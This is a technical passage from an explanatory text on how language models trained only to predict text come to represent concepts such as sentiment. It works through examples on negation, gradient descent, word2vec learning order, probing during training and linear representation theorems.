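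The same word can therefore add to the total in one place and subtract from it in another. Suppose "great" is 4:1 evidence for a favourable review, but "not great" is 4:1 evidence for an unfavourable one. A network that gave "great" +2 wherever it occurred and "not" zero would reach a posterior of 0.8 for "favourable" after "not great", when the correct value is 0.2. It would then give "happy" a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.26, and its expected loss would be 1.55 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the earlier text.

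Adding up a fixed score for each word can't account for "not". If "great" counts +2, "not" has to be below −2 for "not great" to come out negative. If "bad" counts −2, "not" has to be above +2 for "not bad" to come out positive. No single number satisfies both conditions, so the network has to work out the sentiment from the combination of words. It may also have to retain the "not" over several words, as in "not nearly as great as I had hoped".

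Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015), in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, found this behaviour in a network trained to predict beer reviews one character at a time. They compared "this beer is great" with "this beer is not great", and "this beer is bad" with "this beer is not bad". Adding "not" lowered the rating that best fitted the "great" sentence and raised the rating that best fitted the "bad" sentence. Unlike Radford and colleagues, they gave their network each review's star rating as an extra input during training, so it did not discover ratings by itself. But nobody programmed it with a rule for negation or a list of words.

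Because the network took the rating as an input, Lipton and colleagues could also run the log-odds calculation directly, by adding up the log-probabilities of a text's characters under different ratings. In one of their examples, the best-fitting rating turned negative at the "f" of "awful", the first letter that rules out "awesome". However, the method depends on how well the network estimates each character's probability, and as a classifier it was biased towards positive ratings. It misclassified 7 of 500 positive reviews and 206 of 500 negative ones, while a standard classifier based on short word sequences made 83 mistakes in all.

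### Tests on artificial and real text

Andreas tested the argument on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed only the statements in a set A, one third only those in a set B, and one third everything in both. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a recurrent network to predict the articles without giving it the authors' types. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth statement recovered the type with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, this is about as good as any reader could do, because in about 2% of articles an author who believes everything happens to choose the first five statements from one set, and can't yet be distinguished from an author who believes only that set. The network learned nearly all the available information about the author's type from prediction alone,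 though real reviews give much messier evidence of sentiment.

The value of sentiment is harder to measure in real text. Lipton and colleagues compared networks trained on beer reviews by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. The median perplexity over test reviews was 2.22 for a network given only the text and 2.07 for one also given the rating, a drop from 1.15 to 1.05 bits per character. A network given the author's identity instead of the rating did slightly better, with a median of 2.03, so knowing a writer's habits was at least as useful for prediction as knowing their opinion.

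A saving of 0.10 bits per character is suspiciously large. It adds up to 50 bits over a 500-character review, but a nine-step rating contains at most 3.2 bits. The rating could not have helped that much if the first network had already been inferring it as well as possible. Perhaps the first network inferred ratings badly. But the network with ratings also started from the first network's finished weights and trained further, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

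*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) measured how much earlier text helps prediction, without examining what kind of information it contains. The researchers compared a model that predicts each word of a news article from the two words before it with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that used the whole article so far. On average, words became harder for the two-word model to predict over the course of an article, but for GPT-2 they quickly became easier at the beginning. The researchers also trained one copy of GPT-2 on articles with their titles and another on articles without. The title made the first words of the article much easier to predict, but after 100 words it helped only marginally. This fits the limit on how much a predictor can gain from knowing a latent variable in advance, since a hundred words of an article reveal most of what its title does.

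Context keeps improving prediction over much longer distances than sentiment could explain. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the loss of several language models on web pages was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context. They argued that increasingly precise estimates of a latent variable shared by the whole text could fully explain this only if the text were implausibly predictable once the variable was fixed, at less than half a bit per character. With a two-valued variable like the one in the "happy" example, the improvement would stop much earlier, because a few dozen cues leave almost no doubt about its value. Names, topics and events from earlier in the text must account for most of the benefit over long distances.

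This also makes the assumption behind the 0.531-bit ceiling false for real reviews. Mentioning a hammock makes the word "hammock" more likely later in the review, whatever the reviewer thinks of it. The whole context can therefore save more than I(*X*; *Z* | *L*), and sentiment accounts for only some of the saving.

### Limits of the argument

The argument so far concerns the best possible predictor. A real network has limited size and training, so gradient descent may not find a useful variable. Inferring sentiment may also reduce the loss only slightly, and learning to spell common words reduces it far more. If a word as sensitive to sentiment as "happy" appeared once in every 200 bytes, inferring sentiment would reduce the loss by at most 0.0027 bits per byte, compared with the Amazon network's total loss of 1.12.

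A network could also get the benefit without storing sentiment as such, by linking each cue directly to each word that the cue makes more likely. With 1,000 cues and 1,000 affected words, that would take a million links. It would take only 2,000 if every cue fed into one running number and every affected word depended on that number, but the loss would be the same for both designs. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the number has a unit of its own. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that a network's internal numbers can be mixed together reversibly without changing any prediction, provided that the output weights change to match.

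The distinctions that best predict text may not be the ones people would draw between reviews. A person would see praise for a product and praise for its seller as different opinions, but if both lead to the same continuations, a model can treat them as the same without predicting any worse. Angry and bored reviews are both negative, but they continue in different ways, so a model predicts better if it distinguishes them.

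How much a network gains from inferring sentiment also depends on what else the text contains. If every review began with its star rating, a network could use the rating to predict the rest of the review and would gain much less from inferring sentiment from the wording. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar effect in text generated from artificial grammars. Training with labels for the source of each text left the average loss about the same, but made models worse at inferring the source from the text when the label was missing.

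Next-token training does not reward a network for representing a property of the writer that doesn't improve its predictions, however important that property may be to people. For example, if a reviewer hated a film but wrote a review that nobody could distinguish from sincere praise, knowing the reviewer's true opinion would not help predict any word in the review.

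## How training produces a concept that no programmer specified

A running estimate of sentiment would lower the loss, but that doesn't explain how gradient descent produces one from random weights.

### What the programmers write

The people who build a text predictor choose its architecture (the formulas that turn one list of numbers into the next), its size, the loss, the corpus and the optimiser, the rule for converting slopes into changes of the weights. Radford and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.0005 to zero. They chose an architecture by training smaller candidates for one pass through the reviews and comparing how well each predicted text, so this choice also depended on prediction rather than sentiment.

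None of these choices gives a meaning to any unit. All 4,096 units in the 2017 network follow the same formula and differ before training only in their random weights, so nobody could have identified the future sentiment unit by reading the program.

An older way to detect sentiment is to write a lexicon, a list of words with scores. A programmer might give "great" and "wit" +1 and "awful" −1, and add a rule that reverses a word's score if "not" or "doesn't" is among the three words before it. The concept is written in the code, so anyone can look up which words count as favourable and work out where the program will fail. In the sentence about a film that "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", the rule reverses "cleverness" but doesn't reach "wit", "intelligent" or "humor". If all four words start at +1, the total is +2 and the program classifies the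 sentence as positive. The programmer can see the cause and extend the rule to cover more words.

The trained network also responds to "great" and "awful", but its response comes from about 86 million numbers that gradient descent set, none of which has a name or a comment explaining it.

### One step of gradient descent

A single weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose that every review contains either "great" or "awful", equally often, and later either "happy" or "disappointed". Let *s* be +1 after "great" and −1 after "awful". The network has one weight, *w*, and predicts

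ln [*q*(happy) / *q*(disappointed)] = *w* × *s*

The logarithms here are natural, which makes the slopes simpler. As with the 4:1 cue in the earlier example, "happy" follows "great" with probability 0.74 and "awful" with probability 0.26.

If *w* starts at 0, the network gives both words a probability of 0.5 whatever the cue. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is the usual difference between prediction and target, multiplied by *s*:

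slope = (*q*(happy) − *y*) × *s*

where *y* is 1 if the next word was "happy" and 0 if it was "disappointed". There are four possible reviews:

| Cue | Next word | Slope at *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| great | happy | (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 |
| great | disappointed | (0.5 − 0) × 1 = +0.5 |
| awful | disappointed | (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −0.5 |
| awful | happy | (0.5 − 1) × (−1) = +0.5 |

The slope is −0.5 for 74% of reviews and 0.5 for the other 26%, so the average slope is 0.74 × (−0.5) + 0.26 × 0.5 = −0.24. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope, so *w* rises. With a learning rate of 1, it goes from 0 to 0.24, then to 0.42 and 0.56, in smaller and smaller steps. The first step lowers the average loss from 1 bit to 0.927 bits. The slope reaches zero when the predicted probability after "great" is 0.74, at *w* = ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The loss is then 0.827 bits, the lowest possible with this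 cue.

The program used no labels, only two words from each review, the cue and the word that came later. The same arithmetic would link "salt" to "pepper" if the two often occurred together, though a person might describe a weight of 1.05 as knowledge that "great" is favourable.

The example simplifies the problem by putting "great" and "awful" on a common scale in advance, with *s* set to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A real network receives bytes or tokens with no such scale, so it has to learn which words belong at which end.

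### One hidden unit for many word pairs

One hidden unit can link 1,000 cue words to 1,000 later words with 2,000 weights, whereas direct links would need a million. The two designs learn differently, even if they reach the same loss on the training text.

A direct weight between "superb" and "delighted" can learn their association only from reviews that contain "superb". This takes a long time if "superb" is rare, and it never happens if "delighted" never follows "superb" in the corpus. With a hidden unit, the network can learn from "superb … happy" that "superb" should raise the unit's activation, and from "great … delighted" that the unit should raise the probability of "delighted". It then predicts "delighted" after "superb" without having been trained on the two together. Every review with a sentiment word provides some evidence about the shared weights.

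The hidden unit also changes the course of learning. If a cue has incoming weight *a* and a later word has outgoing weight *b*, the product *ab* replaces the direct weight *w*, and the slope for each new weight is the slope for *w* multiplied by the other weight. If both weights start at 0.1, the first step raises each to about 0.124, so the product rises only from 0.010 to 0.015, whereas the direct weight rose from 0 to 0.24. As each weight grows, it makes the other grow faster, so the product rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches 1.05.

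If both weights started at zero, neither would ever move, which is one reason programmers start from random numbers. If both started slightly below zero, they would end up negative. Their product and the network's predictions would be the same, but the unit would be high after unfavourable words. The starting numbers may therefore decide whether a sentiment unit is high after favourable or unfavourable words, which is consistent with the reversed unit found in some copies of the 2017 network.

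With 1,000 later words, the slope for each incoming weight is a sum of 1,000 contributions. If the outgoing weights already have roughly the right signs, these contributions reinforce each other, and the unit learns much faster than it would from any one pair. A network should therefore learn a pattern that affects many words before one that affects only a few.

### The order in which features are learned

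Researchers have turned this reasoning into exact formulas for word2vec, a simple kind of language model from 2013. Word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, called its embedding. The product of two embeddings is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training raises this product for words that occur near each other in the text and lowers it for words paired at random. Word2vec ignores word order, so it can't handle "not great", but like next-token prediction it uses no labels.

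Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation and solved for the whole course of training. They proved that the simplified model fits the products of its embeddings to a table with one entry for each pair of words:

*M* = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

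*P*ᵢⱼ is how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. An entry of zero means that the two words occur near each other no more or less often than they would by chance.

Suppose that "great", "happy", "awful" and "disappointed" occur near words of their own kind 5/3 times as often as chance, and near words of the opposite kind 3/5 times as often. These figures are invented to give round entries, which are +0.5 for words of the same kind and −0.5 for opposites:

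| | great | happy | awful | disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| happy | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| awful | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| disappointed | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

We can reproduce all sixteen entries in the table by assigning 0.71 to "great" and "happy" and −0.71 to "awful" and "disappointed", then multiplying the numbers for each pair of words. The product is 0.5 when the signs match and −0.5 when they differ. A model fitted to this table learns a sentiment scale, although the table contains only counts of words near other words.

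A pattern of this sort, one score per word, is an eigenvector of the table. Its strength is its eigenvalue, λ, which is the sum of the squared scores, here 4 × 0.5 = 2. A real table is a sum of many such patterns. Karkada and colleagues showed that training from very small random weights learns them one after another, the strongest first. Each pattern takes a time of about

(1/λ) × ln(λ / starting size)

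With 2,000 sentiment words instead of four, λ would be 1,000, while an association between just two words would have a λ of 1. If the starting size is 0.01, the model learns the sentiment pattern about 400 times sooner than the two-word association. Real sentiment words aren't so regular, but the calculation shows how a network can learn a concept because it affects many words.

Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and their simplified version on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The two learned similar features, and the simplified version did nearly as well on a standard analogy test (65.1% against 68.0%). The closest words to the first feature were names such as "jones" and "david", while the second had words such as "government" and "council", and the third had "located" and "road". The researchers read these as biography, government and geography, which are common topics in an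 encyclopedia. By the hundredth feature, the meaning was no longer clear. More abstract distinctions, such as the one between "went" and "going", were spread over a handful of features. The researchers do not list sentiment among the features.

The exact formulas apply to an approximation of word2vec that weights word pairs in a particular way and uses the same embedding for a word whether it is the central word or a neighbour. In real word2vec, the features mix slightly as they form, but training overall stays close to the prediction.

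If a variable shared by many words shapes their embeddings, then removing the sentences in which a few of those words occur together should have little effect on how the embeddings are arranged. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested this with the months. In trained embeddings, the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. When the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the circle remained at moderate embedding sizes. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words occur, and those words are enough to put the months in order. Similarly, "great" and "superb" could get similar embeddings without appearing in the same sentence, if both often occur near "recommend".

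Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the argument to models that predict the next token. They describe the training text with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each prefix, and records whether the word ever follows that prefix. In their analysis, training makes the model's internal numbers approach the table's strongest patterns, even though the model never builds the table. They trained a small transformer on made-up sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as growing roots. After 20 passes through the data, the model could distinguish animals from plants. Finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, appeared between the 40th and the 200th pass.

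This theory differs considerably from a working language model. The proof about the order of learning uses a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, and it lets the numbers for each prefix vary freely, whereas a real network has to compute them from the words. The table also ignores how often each word follows a prefix. In the example with one weight, "happy" and "disappointed" both sometimes follow both cues, so all the entries would be the same and the table would contain no information about sentiment. This is probably less of a problem in real text, where most long prefixes are unique.

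Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found that single patterns from simplified stories and Wikipedia text usually had no meaning a person could name. Only combinations of five to seven patterns identified recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names. So the mathematics explains why training finds some shared variables, and roughly in what order, but doesn't guarantee that a given variable will match a human concept such as sentiment.

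The evidence is less direct for larger models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that averages over the corpus are enough to describe the path a real language model follows early in training. Word counts of this kind may therefore give a network its first rough concepts, before it becomes sensitive to context.

### When sentiment appears during training

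Researchers can follow this process directly if a developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The checkpoints cover the first 36,000 steps of training, about 76 billion tokens, at 1,000-step intervals.

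The sentiment test used 210 pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food". At every checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the model's internal numbers over each sentence and trained a linear probe on each of the model's 16 layers. He counted a property as present once the probes' average accuracy reached 70%. Sentiment reached that threshold at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. He tested three other properties the same way. The last column below shows the accuracy of a classifier that used only the words in the sentences.

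| What differs within a pair | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Classifier using words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word ("betrayed" / "greeted") | 1,000 | 96.0% | 86% |
| One adjective of sentiment | 2,000 | 97.6% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | 5,000 | 76.9% | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect syntax | 6,000 | 77.4% | 59% |

The probe succeeded earlier when single words separated the sentences more easily, so the rows follow the same order as the last column. This order therefore doesn't establish that the model learned sentiment before grammar. Reblitz-Richardson warns that we can't tell from the order of onset how much reflects what the model has learned and how much reflects how easy the words make the test.

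At step 2,000 the sentiment probe had an accuracy of 79.0%, about the same as the classifier that used words alone. This result therefore shows only that the model had begun to represent "excellent" and "terrible" differently. The 97.6% accuracy at step 36,000 is harder to explain by word identity. One likely reason is that the model had come to represent similar adjectives in similar ways, so the probe could classify adjectives that were not in its training data. Neither figure shows that the model could work out the sentiment of "not nearly as great as I had hoped", because the test had no such sentences.

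Reblitz-Richardson ran a stricter test for moral meaning, using pairs of sentences in which the verb stayed the same and a mild word changed the moral sense, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. He trained the probe on three of the four types of sentence and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with them. On the finished model the probe reached 84.8%, while the classifier based on words fell to 59.8%. In the early checkpoints this ability emerged between about steps 2,000 and 9,000. A similar test for sentiment would show much better when the concept itself appears, rather than its vocabulary.

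The exact steps are also uncertain. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test of moral meaning with four random splits of the sentences into training and test sets, the onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000. He used only one split for sentiment and syntax, so the variation in their onsets is unknown. All the checkpoints come from a single model, and another training run might produce a different order.

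Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found the opposite order in a recurrent language model, which learned parts of speech before topics. This doesn't contradict the OLMo-2 finding, because a noun is often recognisable from the word alone, while the OLMo-2 syntax test depended on word order and agreement. But the two findings together mean that language models don't always learn meaning before grammar.

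Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy of the same design also helps separate what training adds from what the programmers wrote. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) made this comparison in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* for a different concept, who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained transformers of four sizes to predict Wikipedia text, froze the main layers, and trained a simple readout to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct words. Averaged over five random seeds, networks trained on text scored 36 to 45, compared with 24 to 26 for networks with random weights.

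Training the readout also adjusted the numbers for the input words, but it did so in both kinds of network, so the difference of 12 to 19 points comes from predicting text. Training all the weights on the questions raised the scores to between 45 and 66. The networks had therefore learned part of the concept from predicting text, and very little of it came from the architecture alone.

### How much the programmers influence the result

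Radford and colleagues chose product reviews to train the 2017 network with sentiment in mind, so it did not learn the concept by chance. OpenAI referred to "a carefully-chosen dataset" in its announcement. The team was still surprised that predicting characters was enough to produce the concept, and in a form that people could interpret.

The choice of corpus indirectly shapes what a network learns. In the theory of word2vec-like models, the corpus determines the table of word co-occurrences, which determines which features the model learns and in what order. In a collection of reviews, many words become more or less common depending on the writer's opinion, so a sentiment pattern should be strong. It should be weaker in an encyclopedia, which fits the list of features learned from Wikipedia, though nobody has compared the two collections using the same model.

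The effect of the corpus is visible even among tasks that concern opinion. On customer reviews, the 2017 network, which was trained on reviews, scored 91.4%, while the best version of skip-thought vectors, which was trained on novels, scored 83.1%. On MPQA, a set of opinion phrases from news articles, skip-thought vectors scored higher, with 89.3% to the network's 88.5%. The two systems also differ in design, so the training text may not be the only cause. Still, the network seems to have learned how customers express opinions, which is narrower than what most people mean by sentiment.

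Networks trained on the same text with the same objective can learn different things if their architectures differ. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained on speech to children, in which separate tokens stood for things in the child's surroundings and for the words spoken about them. Transformers and Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, at first relied on how often the two kinds of token occurred together, and later improved in ways that these counts couldn't explain. An LSTM also picked up the counts but made little use of them to predict the spoken words. This doesn't show that one design is better at learning concepts in general, since the 2017 network that learned sentiment was a type of LSTM. Radford and colleagues suspected that the 2017 network's gates, which act on each unit separately, had made the network more likely to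 put sentiment in a single unit.

This kind of influence gives programmers much less direct control than writing a lexicon does. For example, "cheap" is praise in some reviews and a complaint in others. With a lexicon, a programmer can decide how to score the word and change one line. To make a text predictor treat "cheap" as a complaint, the programmer has to change the training text or adjust the trained network, then test how that affected "cheap" and everything else.

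The programmer also cannot find the concept by reading the code, because the code would be the same for a network trained on tax law. For a word2vec-like model, the features can be calculated from the text without any training. Karkada and colleagues (2025) report that this calculation takes about ten minutes for 10,000 words on a consumer graphics card. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a network like the 2017 one, so its developers could find the sentiment unit only by examining the trained network.

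## What form a learned concept takes inside the network

Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracks sentiment, but a network can also represent sentiment in other forms, and a method that finds one form can miss another.

### Four possible forms

The simplest form a learned concept can take is a single unit, and the next simplest is a direction, which is a weighted sum over many units. A concept with more than two values may need a subspace, which consists of all the combinations of several directions. For example, four directions are enough to represent the probabilities of five possible star ratings given the text, because the probabilities sum to one and the fifth can be calculated from the other four.

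A network can also hold information that no weighted sum extracts. Suppose two units each have the value 1 or −1, and a review is favourable exactly when the values match. The product of the values is then 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. But any weighted sum of the values averages zero over the two matching cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two mismatched cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No cut-off can therefore separate the matching cases from the mismatched ones, so a linear probe gets at least one of the four wrong.

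The loss alone doesn't determine whether a concept is stored in a single unit or as a direction across many units. Hong proved that a network's numbers can be mixed reversibly without changing its predictions, so a sentiment unit in the last layer could become a direction across many units without changing the loss. But the output layer computes every token's score as a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, so it can't use information that no weighted sum can extract. This is a reason to expect concepts in the last layer to be directions or subspaces.

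### A theorem that predicts directions

*I Predict Therefore I Am* turns this idea into a theorem. It assumes that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as sentiment, topic and tense, produce both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y*, and that *x* helps to predict *y* only through these concepts. For a network that predicts perfectly, and under further conditions, it derives

f(*x*) ≈ A[log p(*c* | *x*)] + b

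Here f(*x*) is the list of numbers in the last layer after the network has read *x*. *c* is one combination of values for all the concepts, such as "favourable, about a film, past tense", and p(*c* | *x*) is the posterior probability of that combination. The square brackets denote the list of log posteriors, one for each possible combination. A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and both are the same for every text.

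The derivation starts from the output layer, which gives each token the score f(*x*) · g(*y*). Here g(*y*) is the token's own list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Because of the softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

f(*x*) · [g(happy) − g(disappointed)] = ln [P(happy | *x*) / P(disappointed | *x*)]

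If the network predicts perfectly, the right-hand side depends only on the posterior. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If f(*x*) has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent equations determine all of them. The diversity condition is that the vocabulary has enough tokens with different enough weights to supply these equations. This condition is mild because weights that start at random and change during training almost never end up exactly dependent on one another.

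The equations imply that f(*x*) is a function of the posterior. For f(*x*) to be linear in the posterior's logarithm, the theorem also needs near-invertibility, meaning that a reader could almost always recover the concepts from the text. The shortfall from exact invertibility is ε = 1 − p(*c*\* | *x*, *y*), where *c*\* is the most probable combination of concepts given the text and the next token.

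Two more conditions keep the error small. First, for any two tokens used in the equations, the probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same given either token alone. The total variation distance (TV) measures the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Second, given the text, replacing one of these next tokens with another must change the log posterior of any combination by at most a small amount δ. The error in each equation is then at most about 2 × TV × |log ε| + δ.

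The formula turns a two-valued concept into a direction. Take two texts that differ only in sentiment, and suppose a reader could identify the sentiment of each with 99% certainty. The log posteriors of "favourable" and "unfavourable" are −0.01 and −4.61 for the favourable text, and the other way round for the unfavourable one. Subtracting one list from the other gives (4.6, −4.6), or 4.6 × (1, −1). A multiplies this by fixed weights, so

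f(favourable text) − f(unfavourable text) ≈ 4.6 × *v*

where *v* is the same list of numbers for every such pair. This would explain why Du and colleagues could find a sentiment direction by subtracting the internal numbers of paired texts. It would also explain why linear probes work, and why adding a multiple of *v* to the last layer should shift the predictions towards favourable text. With three or more values, the differences fill a subspace instead.

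To test this, the researchers used pairs of words that differ in one of 27 respects, such as singular and plural or English and French. They compared the direction found by subtracting one word's representation from the other's with the weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of word apart. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, each probe lined up much better with the direction for its own concept than with the others. The result held when they computed directions and probes from separate halves of the words, and eight further sets of pairs, including "good" and "bad", gave a similar pattern. These tests are good evidence for shared directions, but they don't cover the more specific claim that the value along a direction follows the logarithm of a posterior.

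### Conditions that real text may break

The review that continues with "happy" or "disappointed" illustrates a problem with the theorem. As before, "happy" has a probability of 0.9 in favourable reviews and 0.1 in unfavourable ones. By the theorem's formula, the difference between the two words' scores is 0.8 times the log-odds (in natural logarithms) that the review is favourable.

| Posterior for "favourable" | Log-odds | Score difference from the formula | Correct score difference |
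|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.941 | 2.77 | 2.22 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.68 | 2.11 |

The formula is accurate after one cue but far off when the sentiment is almost certain. The log-odds grow without limit, but the correct difference never exceeds ln 9, or 2.20, because some happy-sounding reviews end in "disappointed". The error arises because the theorem requires a total variation distance near zero. Here the distance is 0.8, since "happy" on its own suggests a favourable review with probability 0.9 and "disappointed" with probability 0.1. Leaving such words out of the equations doesn't help, because the same f(*x*) must also score them correctly. The approximation is therefore worst for the words that depend most on sentiment.

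The theorem also has an exact version for ε = 0, but the proof seems to drop terms that contain the logarithm of zero.

Near-invertibility is also doubtful. "The food was" doesn't reveal the writer's opinion, and even a whole review may not determine every concept behind it. The researchers estimated ε by rescaling the probabilities from their 27 probes to sum to one. Even among the 5% of cases where one concept dominated most, their estimate was about 0.75, which they describe as small. The resulting error terms, 0.02 to 0.09, are small only because the logarithm of 0.75 is close to zero. With the same distances and an ε of 0.01, they would be about 16 times larger. The figure of 0.75 is also a poor estimate of ε. Each probe tests for a different concept, and several concepts can be present at once, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one makes confident predictions look uncertain.

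The theorem covers only the last layer, but researchers often find concepts in the middle layers. The paper acknowledges that some linear representations fade or change before the output.

### The posterior as a point in a triangle

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* tested a different prediction on artificial sequences, where the exact posterior is known. The sequences came from Mess3, a hidden Markov model that moves at random between three hidden states and emits the token A, B or C at each step.

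A posterior over three states consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the centre for three equal probabilities. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule:

new posterior = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the current posterior, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting token *x*. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. After many tokens there are copies within copies, so the possible posteriors form a fractal.

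The researchers trained a small transformer to predict these sequences, recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer, and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that best matched the true posteriors. Plotted in two dimensions using these sums, the points formed the predicted fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

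Mess3 can't show whether the network represents the hidden states or only the next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, for Mess3, the posterior over hidden states and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. A linear readout that finds one will therefore find the other.

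The 2024 researchers addressed this with a second process, in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. This process has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between the next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. No single layer held the full set of posteriors, so the regression could recover them only from all the layers together.

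Good prediction doesn't require a linear form, either. The researchers cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this second process perfectly but doesn't represent the posteriors linearly. It seems that gradient descent tends to find the linear form.

### The posterior or its logarithm

In the theorem, the network's internal numbers are linear in the logarithm of the posterior, while in the triangle experiment they are linear in the posterior itself. Both forms are useful for prediction, but at different steps of the calculation.

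As in the "happy" example, the correct next-token probability is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the posterior, so it is linear in the posterior. If the hidden state can change between tokens, the update for that change is also linear, because each state's new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones. But the softmax exponentiates each score, so the scores must be logarithms of probabilities, up to a shared constant. Independent pieces of evidence about a fixed property, such as a reviewer's settled opinion, also combine by adding logarithms.

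The posterior and its log-odds are hard to tell apart when the posterior is between 0.2 and 0.8, because the log-odds there stay within 16 percent of a straight line, 4 × (posterior − 0.5). They differ clearly only when the posterior is near 0 or 1. In the "happy" example, the correct score difference follows the posterior more closely than the log-odds. As the posterior rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the score difference divided by (posterior − 0.5) rises from 3.5 to 4.3, while the score difference divided by the log-odds falls from 0.75 to 0.46.

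A network may also hold both forms. In the Mess3 transformer, the prediction depends only on the differences between three token scores, which use two of the 64 directions. The other directions could hold a linear copy of the posterior. To decide which form sentiment takes, researchers would need reviews with known posteriors, including some close to certainty.

### From artificial sequences to large language models

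*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found the linear form of the posterior in recurrent networks as well as in transformers. The finding may therefore apply to recurrent networks like the one from 2017, although these tests also used artificial sequences.

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same structure in six openly available language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 random-looking letters generated by a hidden Markov model. They did no further training, so the language model could learn the process only from the prompt. Across 40 processes, a linear regression on the best layer recovered the posterior with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

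The researchers also changed the internal numbers only within the subspace that the regression had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the new values matched the correct posterior, and became much worse when the new values matched an unrelated one. This suggests that the models use the subspace to predict. The researchers had chosen processes that the models predict nearly, but not quite, optimally. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters, even though its internal numbers carried more information than those letters provide.

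*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text that is closer to prose than streams of letters are. It reports that a model trained on this text, which had a planted eight-state variable, held a noisy version of the best possible posterior. But a control model whose training text contained the eight states equally often scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Most of the score may therefore come from recognising the current state rather than from having learned how one state leads to another.

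The evidence is thin for unaltered text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Passive prediction and intervention both supported interpreting the shape as a posterior distribution in only one of the candidate clusters.

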